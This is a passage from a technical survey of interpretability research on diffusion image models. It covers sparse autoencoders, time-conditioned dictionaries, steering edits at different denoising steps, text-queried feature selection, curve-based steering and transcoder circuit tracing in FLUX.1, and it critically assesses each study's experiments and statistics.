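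The researchers used these labels to predict a picture's layout before it was generated. To predict where an object such as a church would appear, they gave each grid position the word vector of its most active features and marked the positions whose vectors were close to "church". On 5,000 test prompts, bottleneck features from the first step predicted the objects' outlines with a mean IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognizable at that step. Accuracy had largely levelled off by the middle of the run.

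The experiment used a DDIM sampler, which normally adds no fresh noise, so the prompt and starting noise together determine the final picture before the first step. This makes the early signal less surprising. The experiment measures how much of the layout the network computes in one pass. The score of 0.26 is hard to judge because the paper gives no score for a crude guess. In Tang and colleagues' test of DAAM on other images, a mask covering the whole picture scored 20.4%.

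The interventions are stronger evidence. To move an object into one quadrant of the picture, Tinaz and colleagues added the directions of all features labelled with its name inside that quadrant and subtracted them elsewhere:

```
inside the quadrant:   Δ′[i, j] = Δ[i, j] + β·Σ f
elsewhere:             Δ′[i, j] = Δ[i, j] − Σ f
```

Here Δ is the bottleneck block's update and β is the strength, which the researchers scaled to the size of the feature activations at each position. For style, they added a single feature's direction across the whole picture. They tried both edits in the early (from t = 1, pure noise, to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) and final (0.2 to 0) parts of the run. The layout test used ten objects and four quadrants, so chance is 25%. The style test used 1,000 prompts, with features for a cartoon look, a beach and a painting. An edit counted as successful if the picture's CLIP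 similarity to the concept rose at all.

| Stage | Object in the chosen quadrant | Style edit successful | Average CLIP gain | LPIPS change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early layout edits moved objects, but early style edits mostly rearranged the scene without applying the style. Midway through denoising, style edits worked and left objects in place, but layout edits failed to move objects. When the researchers strengthened "book" in the top-left quadrant, a teacup there became a book, and the large book elsewhere stayed where it was. Edits in the final steps changed only minor textures.

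The stages were not tested under quite equal conditions. For layout, the researchers used a strength of 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. The weaker push in the middle may explain part of the failure there, although the strengths apply to different dictionaries and aren't directly comparable, and the middle edits already distorted the pictures. The final stage is also half as long as the others. The success rates for style should also be read cautiously, because a random change would raise CLIP similarity about half the time.

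Because each step has a separate dictionary, the researchers picked the three style features at the middle step and looked for their counterparts at the other steps by comparing word vectors. An early feature with a similar label may not represent the same style, so some of the early failures could be due to incorrect matches.

### Conditioning the dictionary on the timestep

A single dictionary for all steps avoids the matching problem, but its encoder has to cope with activations whose typical size and average change with the noise level. Huang and colleagues handled this in PixArt-α by adjusting each activation x before encoding it:

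```
x_mod = x·(1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)
```

A small network computes the scale and shift from the timestep t. It starts from the weights that PixArt-α uses to adapt its layers to the noise level. The rest is a TopK autoencoder, with a separate one for each block, so a feature has the same direction at every step. For training, the researchers added noise to 80,000 captioned images and recorded the activations, instead of recording complete generation runs.

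The time input slightly improved reconstruction on held-out images, lowering the mean squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102 and raising the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction from 0.962 to 0.964. Training on a random sixteenth of the image positions had already raised the cosine similarity by more, from 0.935 to 0.962. These autoencoders are much less sparse than those for SDXL Turbo, with about 3,700 features active at each position (5% of 73,728), compared with 10 to 160.

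In the published version of the paper, Huang and colleagues (2026) also measured how reconstruction affects the images. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 7.30 to 7.93 with a plain autoencoder and to 7.45 with the time input. On a benchmark of compositional prompts, the score for matching colours to objects fell from 0.688 to 0.602 with the plain autoencoder and to 0.647 with the time input. The time input therefore recovered about half the loss, as it also did in FLUX.1 dev.

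The benefit can be much larger elsewhere. Mazur and colleagues used the same kind of adjustment when they trained transcoders, sparse networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, on FLUX.1 schnell. Without it, transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

Huang and colleagues then used their dictionary to study the order in which a picture forms. They report that the sparse features change abruptly around the step at which contours appear, and they take this as support for coarse-to-fine generation, in which outlines form before details. The 2025 version doesn't include the number of pictures that show this change, and the published version omits the section describing it.

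In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one time-conditioned dictionary on SDXL for all 50 steps and the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied. The blocks share this dictionary through small adapters, one per block, so their features are directly comparable. For most concepts, down.2.1 contributed most throughout the run, but its share generally declined while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. In down.2.1, the average overlap between a concept's five leading features and its five at the start of the run fell from 0.75 to 0.49. For trains, benches, horses and airplanes, leading features of down.2.1 faded as leading features of up.0.1 emerged. This fits Surkov and colleagues' finding that edits in up.0.1 become effective later in a run than edits in down.2.1.

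Time conditioning seems to matter little for this dictionary. When Lei and Yao retrained the dictionary without it, the overlap between the features selected for a concept in different parts of the denoising run fell only from 0.735 to 0.720.

### Training on what changes

A time-conditioned dictionary still encodes each step separately. An autoencoder trained on the activations from all the steps, joined into one long vector, could learn features that span the whole run. Yeung and colleagues expected such an autoencoder to use most of its features for content that the network merely carries forward, so their method, ReSAE, removes whatever a linear model can predict from the previous timestep.

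They recorded the bottleneck's cross-attention update in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of the 50 steps, numbered here as timesteps 0 to 5. For each image position and each pair of neighbouring timesteps, they fitted a matrix W and an offset b by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalizes large weights. Each activation a after the first is then replaced by its residual r, the part that the prediction misses:

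```
r_i   = a_i − (W_i·a_{i−1} + b_i)        i = 1, …, 5
input = [a_0, r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4, r_5]
```

The fitted prediction explains 66.5% of the variance of the later timesteps, compared with 57.4% for copying.

A one-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose a feature for grass appears at timestep 2 with strength 4 and then stays unchanged, so that the best prediction is simply the previous value (W = 1, b = 0):

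```
timestep          0   1   2   3   4   5
raw trajectory    0   0   4   4   4   4
prediction        –   0   0   4   4   4
residual          0   0   4   0   0   0
```

In the raw trajectory, a feature for grass is active at four timesteps, and a feature present from the start would be active at all six. In the residuals, the grass feature is active only at the timestep where the grass enters. Suppose a small detail then adds 1 at timestep 5. An autoencoder that leaves out the detail makes a squared error of 1 in both versions, but the squared values sum to 73 in the raw trajectory and only 17 in the residuals. The late detail is therefore a larger share of what the autoencoder has to reconstruct in the residuals.

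The transformation loses no information, because anyone with the first activation, the residuals and the fitted predictions can rebuild the trajectory. It changes only how the training loss counts errors. If e_i is the reconstruction error at timestep i, then, leaving out a rescaling of each timestep,

```
raw loss      = ‖e_0‖² + Σ ‖e_i‖²
residual loss = ‖e_0‖² + Σ ‖e_i − W_i·e_{i−1}‖²
```

Missing the grass altogether adds 4 × 16 = 64 to the raw loss but only 16 to the residual loss, which counts the error once.

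To interpret a feature, the researchers convert its direction back into a trajectory. If u_i is the part of the direction that belongs to timestep i, the feature's trajectory φ is

```
φ_0 = u_0
φ_i = W_i·φ_{i−1} + u_i
```

For the grass, u = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives φ = (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The u values show when the feature enters, and comparing φ with the activations at each position shows where it is. In one example from the paper, a feature for the lawn or driveway in front of a house enters between timesteps 1 and 2 and persists.

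Yeung and colleagues compared ReSAE with an autoencoder trained on the raw trajectories. Both used 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per trajectory. ReSAE explained more of the variance of the residuals (0.31, against 0.18 for the raw version) but less of the variance of the activations (0.47, against 0.58). The raw version is trained directly to reconstruct activations. In ReSAE, an error at one timestep carries over into all the later ones when the researchers rebuild the trajectory. When they supplied the true previous activation at each timestep, ReSAE did better, explaining 0.76 of the variance against 0.72.

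ReSAE's features are also more concentrated in time. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the temporal profile (the squared change beyond the linear prediction) fell on one transition, compared with 4% for the raw version. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which uses the same linear predictions as ReSAE's training. With plain differences between timesteps, the figures were 59% and 37%. Features concentrated in time aren't necessarily meaningful. The researchers selected eight late features by a fixed rule, and only one, for necklaces on display busts, had top pictures that all showed the same object.

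### Recovering the moment of a prompt switch

If the timing of a feature is meaningful, the features should show when a change entered a run. Yeung and colleagues tested this with 290 prompt pairs from RIEBench. They started each run with one prompt, such as one for a cat, and switched to the other, such as one for a tiger, at one of four known steps. They compared the features with those of an unswitched run from the same noise and trained a linear classifier to identify the switch step from the difference, a task where chance accuracy is 25%.

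The classifier was right 45% of the time with ReSAE's features and 31% with the raw version's. An early switch changes the picture more, so the size of the difference gives a hint about timing. When the researchers removed the information about size, accuracy rose to 54% for ReSAE and fell to 27% for the raw version. The classifier reached 60% with the activations themselves, so ReSAE's features kept most of the information about timing.

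A second version of the test needed no classifier. The researchers took the five features that changed most, added up their temporal profiles, and chose the first transition at which the sum reached half its maximum. This identified the correct step in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the raw version, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. However, the researchers had specified a different analysis in advance, which weighted the features a classifier relied on and was right in only 36% of cases.

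The researchers also ran the classifier test on the other designs. They trained the shared dictionary in this table on all six timesteps but gave it no time input. They trained the separate dictionaries on residuals, unlike those of Tinaz and colleagues.

| Design | Switch found, all features | Switch found, five features | Raw variance explained | Residual variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
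| Shared dictionary | 35% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Separate dictionary per timestep | 63% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Separate dictionaries located the switch best because each feature belongs to one timestep, so the active features identify the timestep. ReSAE is better for following one feature through a run.

To compare ReSAE with a time-conditioned dictionary modelled on TIDE, the researchers switched the class label at one of three steps in DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from class labels. With five features, ReSAE identified the step in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%. This is weak evidence for ReSAE, because the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the size of the change, and size alone identified the step in about 90% of cases with the TIDE-style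 dictionary. The work also covers only one layer of each model and one sampling schedule.

### Choosing the step for an edit

For steering, the choice of dictionary matters far less than the step at which an edit begins. Yeung and colleagues edited RIEBench images with eight methods and compared the gain in CLIP similarity to the target prompt at equal LPIPS distances from the original. Most differences between methods were within the margin of error, and adding the average difference in activations, without any dictionary, did about as well as ReSAE.

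In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) measured this without working directly with the activations. They began with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", changed it to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen denoising step, and asked a vision-language model whether the finished picture showed an old person. They tested about 800 combinations of concept and context on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-α and FLUX.1 dev.

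The prompt had to specify style, colour, weather, season and time of day early in the run. Age and gender could be added as late as the middle, and accessories often later still. In SDXL, adding an accessory to the prompt with about 41% of the schedule remaining worked half the time. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 dev, the two rectified-flow models, generally fixed these features earlier than the other models did. Unusual combinations also required an earlier prompt switch. For example, a baby could be added later to a playground scene than to a bus stop scene.

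A prompt switch has to come early to change the style, whereas the style edits by Tinaz and colleagues worked best in the middle steps. The two experiments test different things. After a prompt switch, the network has to produce the new style from the text while working from a latent that already has another look. Adding a feature changes the activations directly, with a strength that the researcher chooses. The feature test also had a looser criterion for success, since any rise in CLIP similarity counted. Colour shows a similar contrast. In *SPARE*, a 2026 study of concept removal, changing "green apple" to "red apple" in the prompt after the very early steps of Stable Diffusion no longer changed the colour, whereas colour and texture features in SDXL's up.0.1 block take effect later in the run.

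An editor working with prompts therefore has to request a new style early and accept some change in the composition. Sammani and colleagues found the best compromise at the steps where a prompt switch succeeds 50% to 70% of the time. Switching earlier produced stronger edits but altered more of the original picture. An editor with access to the activations can instead wait until the layout has settled and add a style feature midway through the run.

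Layout edits have to start early in denoising, and removing an object's features may not clear the space it occupied. When Lei and Yao suppressed the features for a horse or a motorcycle in SDXL, another subject, such as a person, could appear with the original shape or position. When they erased a green truck, the background where it had stood turned green. To leave the spot empty, an editor would probably have to change the early layout as well as suppress the object's features.

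## Choosing and steering features in diffusion transformers

A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, and someone who wants to turn a dress red has to find the right one. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the pictures that activate it, but they steer with its decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to an activation. The autoencoder learns one set of weights that determines when a feature activates and another that sets its decoder direction, so a feature that reliably activates on red dresses could do something else when a researcher steers with it.

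### Sparse autoencoders and ITDA on FLUX.1

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained TopK autoencoders on FLUX.1 schnell, with the weights stored in 4 bits. They recorded the residual stream and concentrated on block 18, the last double-stream block, counting from zero. The training images were 256 × 256 pixels, each generated in one denoising step.

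Their first autoencoders explained more than 60% of the variance, but over 99% of the features were dead, with or without the auxiliary loss. FLUX.1's residual stream varies far more along a few dozen directions than along all the others, so an autoencoder can lower its loss by describing those directions and little else. The researchers therefore rotated each activation x onto its principal components and rescaled every component to mean zero and variance one:

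```
x_white = (W·x − μ) / σ
```

After this step, fewer than 30% of the features were dead. Rescaling without the rotation worked about as well.

The team compared these autoencoders with ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), which builds its dictionary from real activations:

```
for each activation x in the data:
    x′ = best sparse combination of the entries so far
    if error(x, x′) > threshold:
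        add x to the dictionary
```

ITDA replaces the autoencoder's encoder with gradient pursuit, an iterative search for a combination of dictionary entries to reconstruct each activation. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and a researcher can trace each entry back to one patch of one image. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the autoencoders did.

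To compare how interpretable the features were, the researchers painted each feature's active regions blue and asked a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to describe the common pattern. The same model then rated how well the description fitted individual pictures. ITDA and an autoencoder with 64,000 features scored about equally, and both generally beat MLP neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. The paper shows the scores only as histograms, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. The researchers also noticed by eye that ITDA entries tended to stand for colours, textures and regions, while autoencoder features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The ratings did not reflect this difference.

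Steering worked less consistently. When Shabalin and colleagues added a feature's direction to part of a picture, the result often resembled the pictures that activate the feature, but only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style had an effect with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with one like "A person". Subtracting a feature removed only small details. Steering during all seven denoising steps caused visible artifacts, so they steered only during the first five. They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related. They give examples of interpretable features that can steer FLUX.1 but don't report success rates, so we can't tell from their work how many can.

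### Finding a feature with a text query

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of feature and measured steering on 1,000 edits. It uses a single feature for each edit and needs only a text query, such as "red dress", to select it, whereas RIEBench needs a second run.

The method first builds an index from 10,000 generated pictures. For each feature, it finds the position in each picture where the feature is most active, keeps the 64 pictures with the strongest activations, and cuts out a small patch around each position. SigLIP 2, a network that places images and texts in a common space as CLIP does, turns each patch into a vector E(patch). The average of these vectors, weighted by the activations a, is the feature's visual centroid v. A text query is then a vector r in the same space, and the method picks the feature whose centroid is most similar to it:

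```
centroid:             v_i = normalize( Σ_j a_ij · E(patch_ij) )

direct query:         r = E("red dress")
contrastive query:    r = normalize( E("red dress") − E("dress") )

chosen feature:       the i with the largest r·v_i
```

Querying directly for "red dress" can pick a feature for dresses in general, because the phrase names both an object and a colour. Subtracting "dress" from the query leaves mostly the colour.

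The edit adds the feature within a mask, as in SDXL Turbo. A segmentation network marks the dress, and the method changes the activation h at every marked position and every step:

```
h′ = h + M·ρ·R(t)·u
```

M is the mask and u is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length one. R(t) is the typical length of an activation at step t, so a strength ρ of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation.

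### Accurate reconstruction with few features in use

Xu and colleagues trained 150 autoencoders on two small diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. They used five layers of each model, three kinds of autoencoder (L1, TopK and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature) and five ways of preparing the input or the starting bias. Every dictionary had 18,432 features.

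An autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still produce an unusable dictionary. A TopK autoencoder in an early layer of Nitro-1-PixArt explained 99.97% of the variance, but only 1.5% of its features had been active during the last 256,000 training activations. Of 184 sampled features, only one was active in at least 64 of 1,000 test pictures, so the text query has almost no features to choose from in such a dictionary.

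Initializing the bias b_pre to the average activation instead of zero often helped. For an L1 autoencoder in the middle of SANA-Sprint, this raised the share of features in use from 19.9% to 85.7%, while explained variance barely changed, from 93.9% to 94.6%. Comparing the two dictionaries by reconstruction alone would hardly reveal the difference. The deepest layer tested had lower explained variance than the earliest layer in all 30 matched comparisons, yet more of its features were in use.

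### The 1,000-case benchmark

The benchmark has 100 target concepts, 20 each for colour, material, pattern, local appearance, and state or geometry. Each concept appears in ten scenes. The original prompt leaves the attribute open in five of them ("a single rose in a garden") and names a competing one in the other five ("a single closed rose bud"). The contrastive query subtracts "rose" in the first case and "rose bud" in the second.

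Xu and colleagues cropped the picture around the target object and measured the gain in the crop's SigLIP 2 similarity to the query. They measured unwanted changes by the LPIPS distance outside the object. The comparison method, Oracle Dense, generates the target picture from a full target prompt and steers along the difference in average activations, much like the plain activation steering that Surkov and colleagues tested. The table gives the gains in thousandths, and the single-feature results use contrastive queries. The third model is the original SANA, from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, used with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

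| Model | Oracle Dense gain | Gain with best dictionary | Share of Oracle Dense gain | Average share, 15 dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 38.8 | 33.4 | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 29.0 | 22.6 | 78% | 69% |
| SANA | 34.8 | 30.0 | 86% | 82% |

A single feature chosen without seeing the target picture thus came fairly close to a direction computed from that picture. In language models, papers disagree on whether features steer better than simpler methods. *AXBENCH* found simple baselines better, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform them.

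Contrastive queries gave larger gains than direct ones in all 45 comparisons. The average gain rose from 21.8 to 30.6 in SANA-Sprint and from 19.8 to 28.4 in SANA, but only from 17.9 to 19.9 in Nitro-1-PixArt. In SANA, contrastive queries improved the match but also increased the change outside the object for all 15 dictionaries. Changing colours and patterns was easier than changing states and shapes, such as opening a closed umbrella. Changes of pose similarly failed in SDXL Turbo.

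Having more searchable features improved steering only up to a point. The three dictionaries with the fewest searchable features steered worst in every setting. But in Nitro-1-PixArt, an L1 dictionary with 1,583 searchable features reached a gain of 22.6, while a TopK dictionary with 18,189 reached 18.5. The query can find a feature whose patches look right, but how well that feature steers also depends on its decoder direction, which the index does not use.

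### The best of ten strengths

The reported gains are higher than a user would get from one attempt. For every case and seed, Xu and colleagues generated pictures at ten strengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, and kept the one with the largest gain. They used SigLIP 2 to select the feature, choose the picture and compute the score. Some of the gain may therefore come from changes that raise SigLIP 2's similarity score without making the dress look redder to a person.

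The highest of ten noisy scores also tends to be positive even for a useless direction. The benchmark's reference methods don't include a random direction, so the size of this effect is unknown. Oracle Dense had the same ten attempts, which makes the comparison fairer but still favours the weaker method. If the selection added 10 thousandths to both scores in SANA-Sprint, the underlying gains would be 23.4 and 28.8, and the share would fall from 86% to 81%. In Nitro-1-PixArt, the same correction would lower the share from 78% to 66%.

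Selection may have helped Oracle Dense slightly outscore pictures generated directly from the target prompt on SANA-Sprint (38.8 against 37.9), since the target prompt had only one attempt per seed. Selecting for gain also affects the measure of unwanted changes, because the researchers took it from the same picture. In one of their examples, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the dress without improving the match.

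A separate experiment on removing styles has a control that the benchmark lacks. The researchers selected one feature for each of ten styles and reversed it wherever it was strongly active. In SANA-Sprint, a classifier no longer recognized the style in 53.8% of the pictures, compared with 3.5% when they reversed the feature for a different style. The figures for Nitro-1-PixArt were 44.0% and 1.2%. The researchers picked the best of 15 dictionaries for each model, but this can't explain such a large difference. The choice of feature therefore matters, although reversing the right one often doesn't remove a style completely. Mosaics were easy to suppress in SANA-Sprint and neon lines were not, while the opposite was true in Nitro-1-PixArt.

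### Choosing features with labelled examples

D-Scope chooses features without labelled pictures. *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses supervision, and applies it to older U-Net models that generate faces, dogs and churches. It trains an autoencoder on the U-Net's bottleneck activations and then, for each concept, a linear map from the feature strengths to a change in the activation. CLIP provides the training signal for the map by comparing the edited picture with a description such as "smiling". The method assigns to each concept the features with the largest weights in its map.

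The researchers measured precision by dividing how much an edit changed a classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change for other attributes. With a single feature, CASL scored 4.5 for smiling, while the best of five other editing methods scored 3.4. For big noses, the scores were 1.06 and 1.04. Each test used only 32 images, and the results varied so much between images that the smaller differences mean little.

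A classifier that used only the top feature for smiling recognized smiles with 67.1% accuracy, and one that used the top 16 features reached 99.3%. But steering with more features made the edits less precise. The extra features evidently carry information about smiling, but they also affect other parts of the face.

In CASL's edits, the selected feature determines how strong the change is at each position, but the change itself comes from the supervised map, which the researchers trained to produce a smile. The edits therefore don't test the autoencoder's own decoder directions. Their success shows that a feature can usefully control where and how strongly a trained edit applies, which is a weaker result than showing that the feature already contains the right direction.

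CASL also transferred poorly to another model. In Baker's comparison of five selection methods on SDXL Turbo, inserting an object with CASL changed the classifier's scores for other objects more than for the intended one. Baker points out that his test differed considerably from CASL's original setting in both model and concepts.

His own method, ESSI, finds features with about 28 trillion operations per concept, roughly 9,000 times fewer than SAeUron. Its best results also needed trial pictures to set the features' strength. This search took another 31 quadrillion operations, so the whole procedure used only about eight times fewer operations than SAeUron. SAeUron still removed objects better, but with strengths from this search, ESSI's features were slightly better at inserting them (a precision of 2.64 against 2.48). The difference is small, but it suggests that researchers should test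 features on the task they want to use them for.

### Steering along a curve

Apart from CASL's trained edits, these methods all steer along a fixed direction. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, from October 2026, questions whether a fixed direction can produce the intermediate stages of an attribute. The researchers wrote prompts for five ordered stages of each attribute, including:

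| Attribute | Stages |
|---|---|
| Hair | straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly, coily |
| Expression | sobbing, frowning, neutral, smiling, laughing |
| Tree | spring, summer, autumn, late winter, deep winter |

They traced the attributes to block 18 of FLUX.1 by activation patching and by the size of the block's updates. They then generated all five stages from the same noise and recorded what the block adds at each image patch.

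If an attribute were a single direction, the average activations of the five stages would lie on a line. The researchers drew a line through the first and last stages and measured how far the intermediate stages were from it, on a scale from 0 (on the line) to 1 (at right angles to it). All of them scored above 0.4, and most above 0.7.

Their method, KANSteer, fits a curve through the stages. An encoder e converts an activation x into a single number z, its position on the curve, and a decoder γ converts a position into a point in activation space. To steer by an amount α, the method moves along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

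```
z  = e(x)
x′ = x + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

if γ(z) = c + z·w, then x′ = x + α·w
```

The last line shows that ordinary steering is the special case in which the curve is straight. When the curve bends, the steering direction depends on where the picture is on it, so steering moves a picture of wavy hair in a different direction from one of straight hair. The decoder is a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, in which each of the 3,072 output coordinates is a separate smooth function of z. The researchers fitted it to the differences between all pairs of stages in 800 sets of pictures. They left out the 1% of patches with the largest updates because these would dominate the squared error.

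The table compares the curve with a single direction. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changes in the way the text describes. FID measures how far the steered pictures are from pictures generated directly from the five prompts, so lower is better. The last measure is the share of the real change in activations that each method fails to reproduce. The researchers chose the steering strengths on separate calibration pictures, which is safer than choosing them on the test cases.

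| Test | Method | Directional CLIP | FID | Unexplained change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, 1 step | line | 0.108 | 47.9 | 0.62 |
| | curve | 0.170 | 28.6 | 0.47 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, 4 steps | line | 0.086 | 38.2 | 0.49 |
| | curve | 0.149 | 28.3 | 0.45 |
| FLUX.1 dev, 50 steps | line | 0.053 | 46.7 | 0.54 |
| | curve | 0.110 | 33.8 | 0.48 |
| Schnell, fitted on the first three stages | line | 0.050 | 89.1 | 0.69 |
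| | curve | 0.110 | 61.7 | 0.55 |

The researchers fitted each curve on one-step activations and used it unchanged in the longer runs. In their examples, as the strength increased along a line, the hair stayed straight at first and then suddenly curled. Following the curve produced wavy hair in between.

### The case for straight directions

A defender of linear directions could reply that an attribute with five stages may involve more than one feature. Suppose sadness and joy are two separate directions, each perfectly straight, with these strengths:

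```
                          sadness   joy
sobbing                      2       0
frowning                     1       0
neutral                      0       0
smiling                      0       1
laughing                     0       2

halfway along the line       1       1
```

The path from sobbing to laughing has a corner at the neutral face because sadness disappears before joy begins. A straight line between the two ends instead passes through a face that is both sad and joyful. This would explain why steering towards a neutral face along the line moved the image slightly the wrong way (a directional CLIP score of −0.010, against 0.093 for the curve). An editor with separate features for sadness and joy could avoid the problem by subtracting sadness and then adding joy. The study compared its curve with only one direction per attribute, so its results don't show whether the representation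 is curved or made up of several linear features that become active at different stages.

The amount of curvature is also open to interpretation. The researchers take a score of 0.7 to mean that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line. If the score is a ratio of lengths, as its name "residual norm" suggests, then by Pythagoras' theorem the component along the line is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71% of the displacement's length. Their analysis of the fitted curves also suggests milder curvature, since a straight line accounts for about 75% of the variation along the curve for hair and 86% for expression. The stages of human age lie close to a line, and linear steering did reach the final stage in that case.

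Results for individual attributes are less uniform than the averages. For the tree in one-step FLUX.1 schnell, the line scored higher than the curve on directional CLIP for summer (0.041 against 0.033) and autumn (0.155 against 0.098), and it changed the rest of the picture less at every stage. The curve scored clearly higher for deep winter (0.303 against 0.194).

The test on unseen stages seems to favour the curve most, because the method had to produce curly and coily hair after fitting only straight to wavy hair. But outside the fitted range, the decoder reduces to one function of z that all coordinates share, multiplied by a fixed vector:

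```
γ(z) = w_b · SiLU(z)

γ(z₂) − γ(z₁) = w_b · (SiLU(z₂) − SiLU(z₁))
```

Every displacement in the extension is a multiple of w_b, so the extension is a straight line. Its advantage over the linear baseline must come from a better direction or from the curved part of the path before it.

These replies are better arguments for linear features than for steering with only one of them. D-Scope's edits change one appearance to another, and a single direction is often enough for that. But a control that gradually changes straight hair into coily hair needs either a curve or several features applied in the right order.

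## Tracing circuits in FLUX.1 and in small trained models

A list of features shows what a network represents at a layer, but not how earlier layers produced it. When FLUX.1 draws a red stop sign although the user asked for a white one, a feature for red surfaces is active in the image stream. To explain the mistake, a researcher needs to know which earlier features activated that feature. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which earlier ones strengthen or weaken later ones. Mazur and colleagues traced such circuits in FLUX.1 schnell. Circuits are easier to isolate in small diffusion transformers, which other researchers have trained from scratch.

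### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to tracing connections because an MLP usually lies between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to thousands of neurons, and a single feature typically involves many of them. The feature's effect on the MLP's output therefore depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP. It has the same two-layer form as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input x. The encoder reads x_mod, the input adjusted for the timestep as in Huang and colleagues' autoencoders:

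```
z  = ReLU(W_enc·x_mod + b_enc)        49,152 feature strengths
y′ = W_dec·z + b_dec                  3,072 numbers, close to MLP(x)
```

The connection between two features depends on how well the first feature's decoder direction (its column of W_dec) matches the row of W_enc that activates the second.

Mazur and colleagues trained the transcoders with the loss

```
L = mean ‖MLP(x) − y′‖² / variance of MLP(x)  +  λ · mean Σ z
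```

The first term measures the prediction error, divided by the variance to make the blocks comparable. The typical size of an MLP's output varies about 13-fold across blocks, streams and steps, so its square varies about 170-fold. The second term is an L1 penalty that keeps most features at zero. Training could reduce this penalty without changing the output by making the columns of W_dec longer and the feature strengths smaller, so the researchers reset every column to length one after each training step.

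The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one for the image stream and one for the text stream in each of the first 16 of FLUX.1's 19 double-stream blocks. Depending on the block, 82 to 605 features were active at an average image position and 23 to 394 at a text position. In three blocks, they also trained sparse autoencoders of the same design. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was similar to the autoencoders' or slightly lower, so making connections traceable did not reduce accuracy.

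The errors still added up when the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs at once, and the final latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the originals. The pictures kept their composition but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### Making the contributions add exactly

Replacing the MLPs is not enough to turn the network into a sum, because attention and normalization are nonlinear too. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem for language models in *Circuit Tracing*, which introduced attribution graphs. These diagrams show how features contribute to one another on a particular prompt. Mazur and colleagues adapted the approach to FLUX.1.

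The researchers run the model once on a prompt and record one denoising step. They then freeze the attention weights at their recorded values, so that each position receives a fixed weighted sum of value vectors. Normalization divides a vector by a number computed from that vector, and they freeze this number too. They also add each transcoder's recorded error, MLP(x) − y′, to its output. Apart from rounding, these changes don't alter the model's output on the recorded input.

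With everything else fixed, the preactivation h of a later feature, its value before the ReLU, is a constant plus a sum of contributions. An earlier feature contributes

```
A = z · (g ⊙ gate)ᵀ · f_dec
```

Here z is the earlier feature's strength and f_dec is the vector it adds. FLUX.1 multiplies the MLP's output by a gate, a set of fixed factors, before adding it to the residual stream (⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate). The gradient g measures how h changes when each coordinate of the residual stream changes slightly. One backward pass through the frozen network computes g for all earlier blocks and positions. Because joint attention mixes the text and image streams, the same formula covers connections from a word to an image patch. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of product, activation times weight, to trace Gemma 3 4B, a model that reads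 images and answers in text.

An invented example for "a white stop sign" shows how the sum works. The target is a feature for red surfaces in the image stream:

```
source                                 strength × weight    contribution
red things, active on "stop sign"          4 × 1.5              +6.0
white, active on "white"                   3 × (−1.0)           −3.0
transcoder errors                                               +1.0
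input embeddings                                                +0.5
constant                                                        −0.5

----
preactivation h                                                  4.0
```

The preactivation is positive, so the red feature is active despite the word "white". Without the first source, h would be −2.0 and the ReLU would set the feature to zero. This subtraction is exact only in the frozen network. In the real model, removing a feature can change the attention weights, the normalization and the set of active features, so the result is a prediction that researchers have to test.

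Freezing also limits what the graph can explain. It shows which information passed through attention, but not why one position attended to another.

### Building and pruning a graph

One backward pass finds everything that contributes directly to the target. To find out what activated those sources, the researchers run another pass for each of them, and so on towards the first block. Since this would take far too many passes, they stop after 1,000, which takes about 40 minutes per graph. They always continue with the features that have the most influence on the target, including influence through other features. To compute this, they divide the absolute size of each connection by the total for all connections into the same feature. If N is the matrix of these shares, the strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the sum over all paths is

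```
B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I
```

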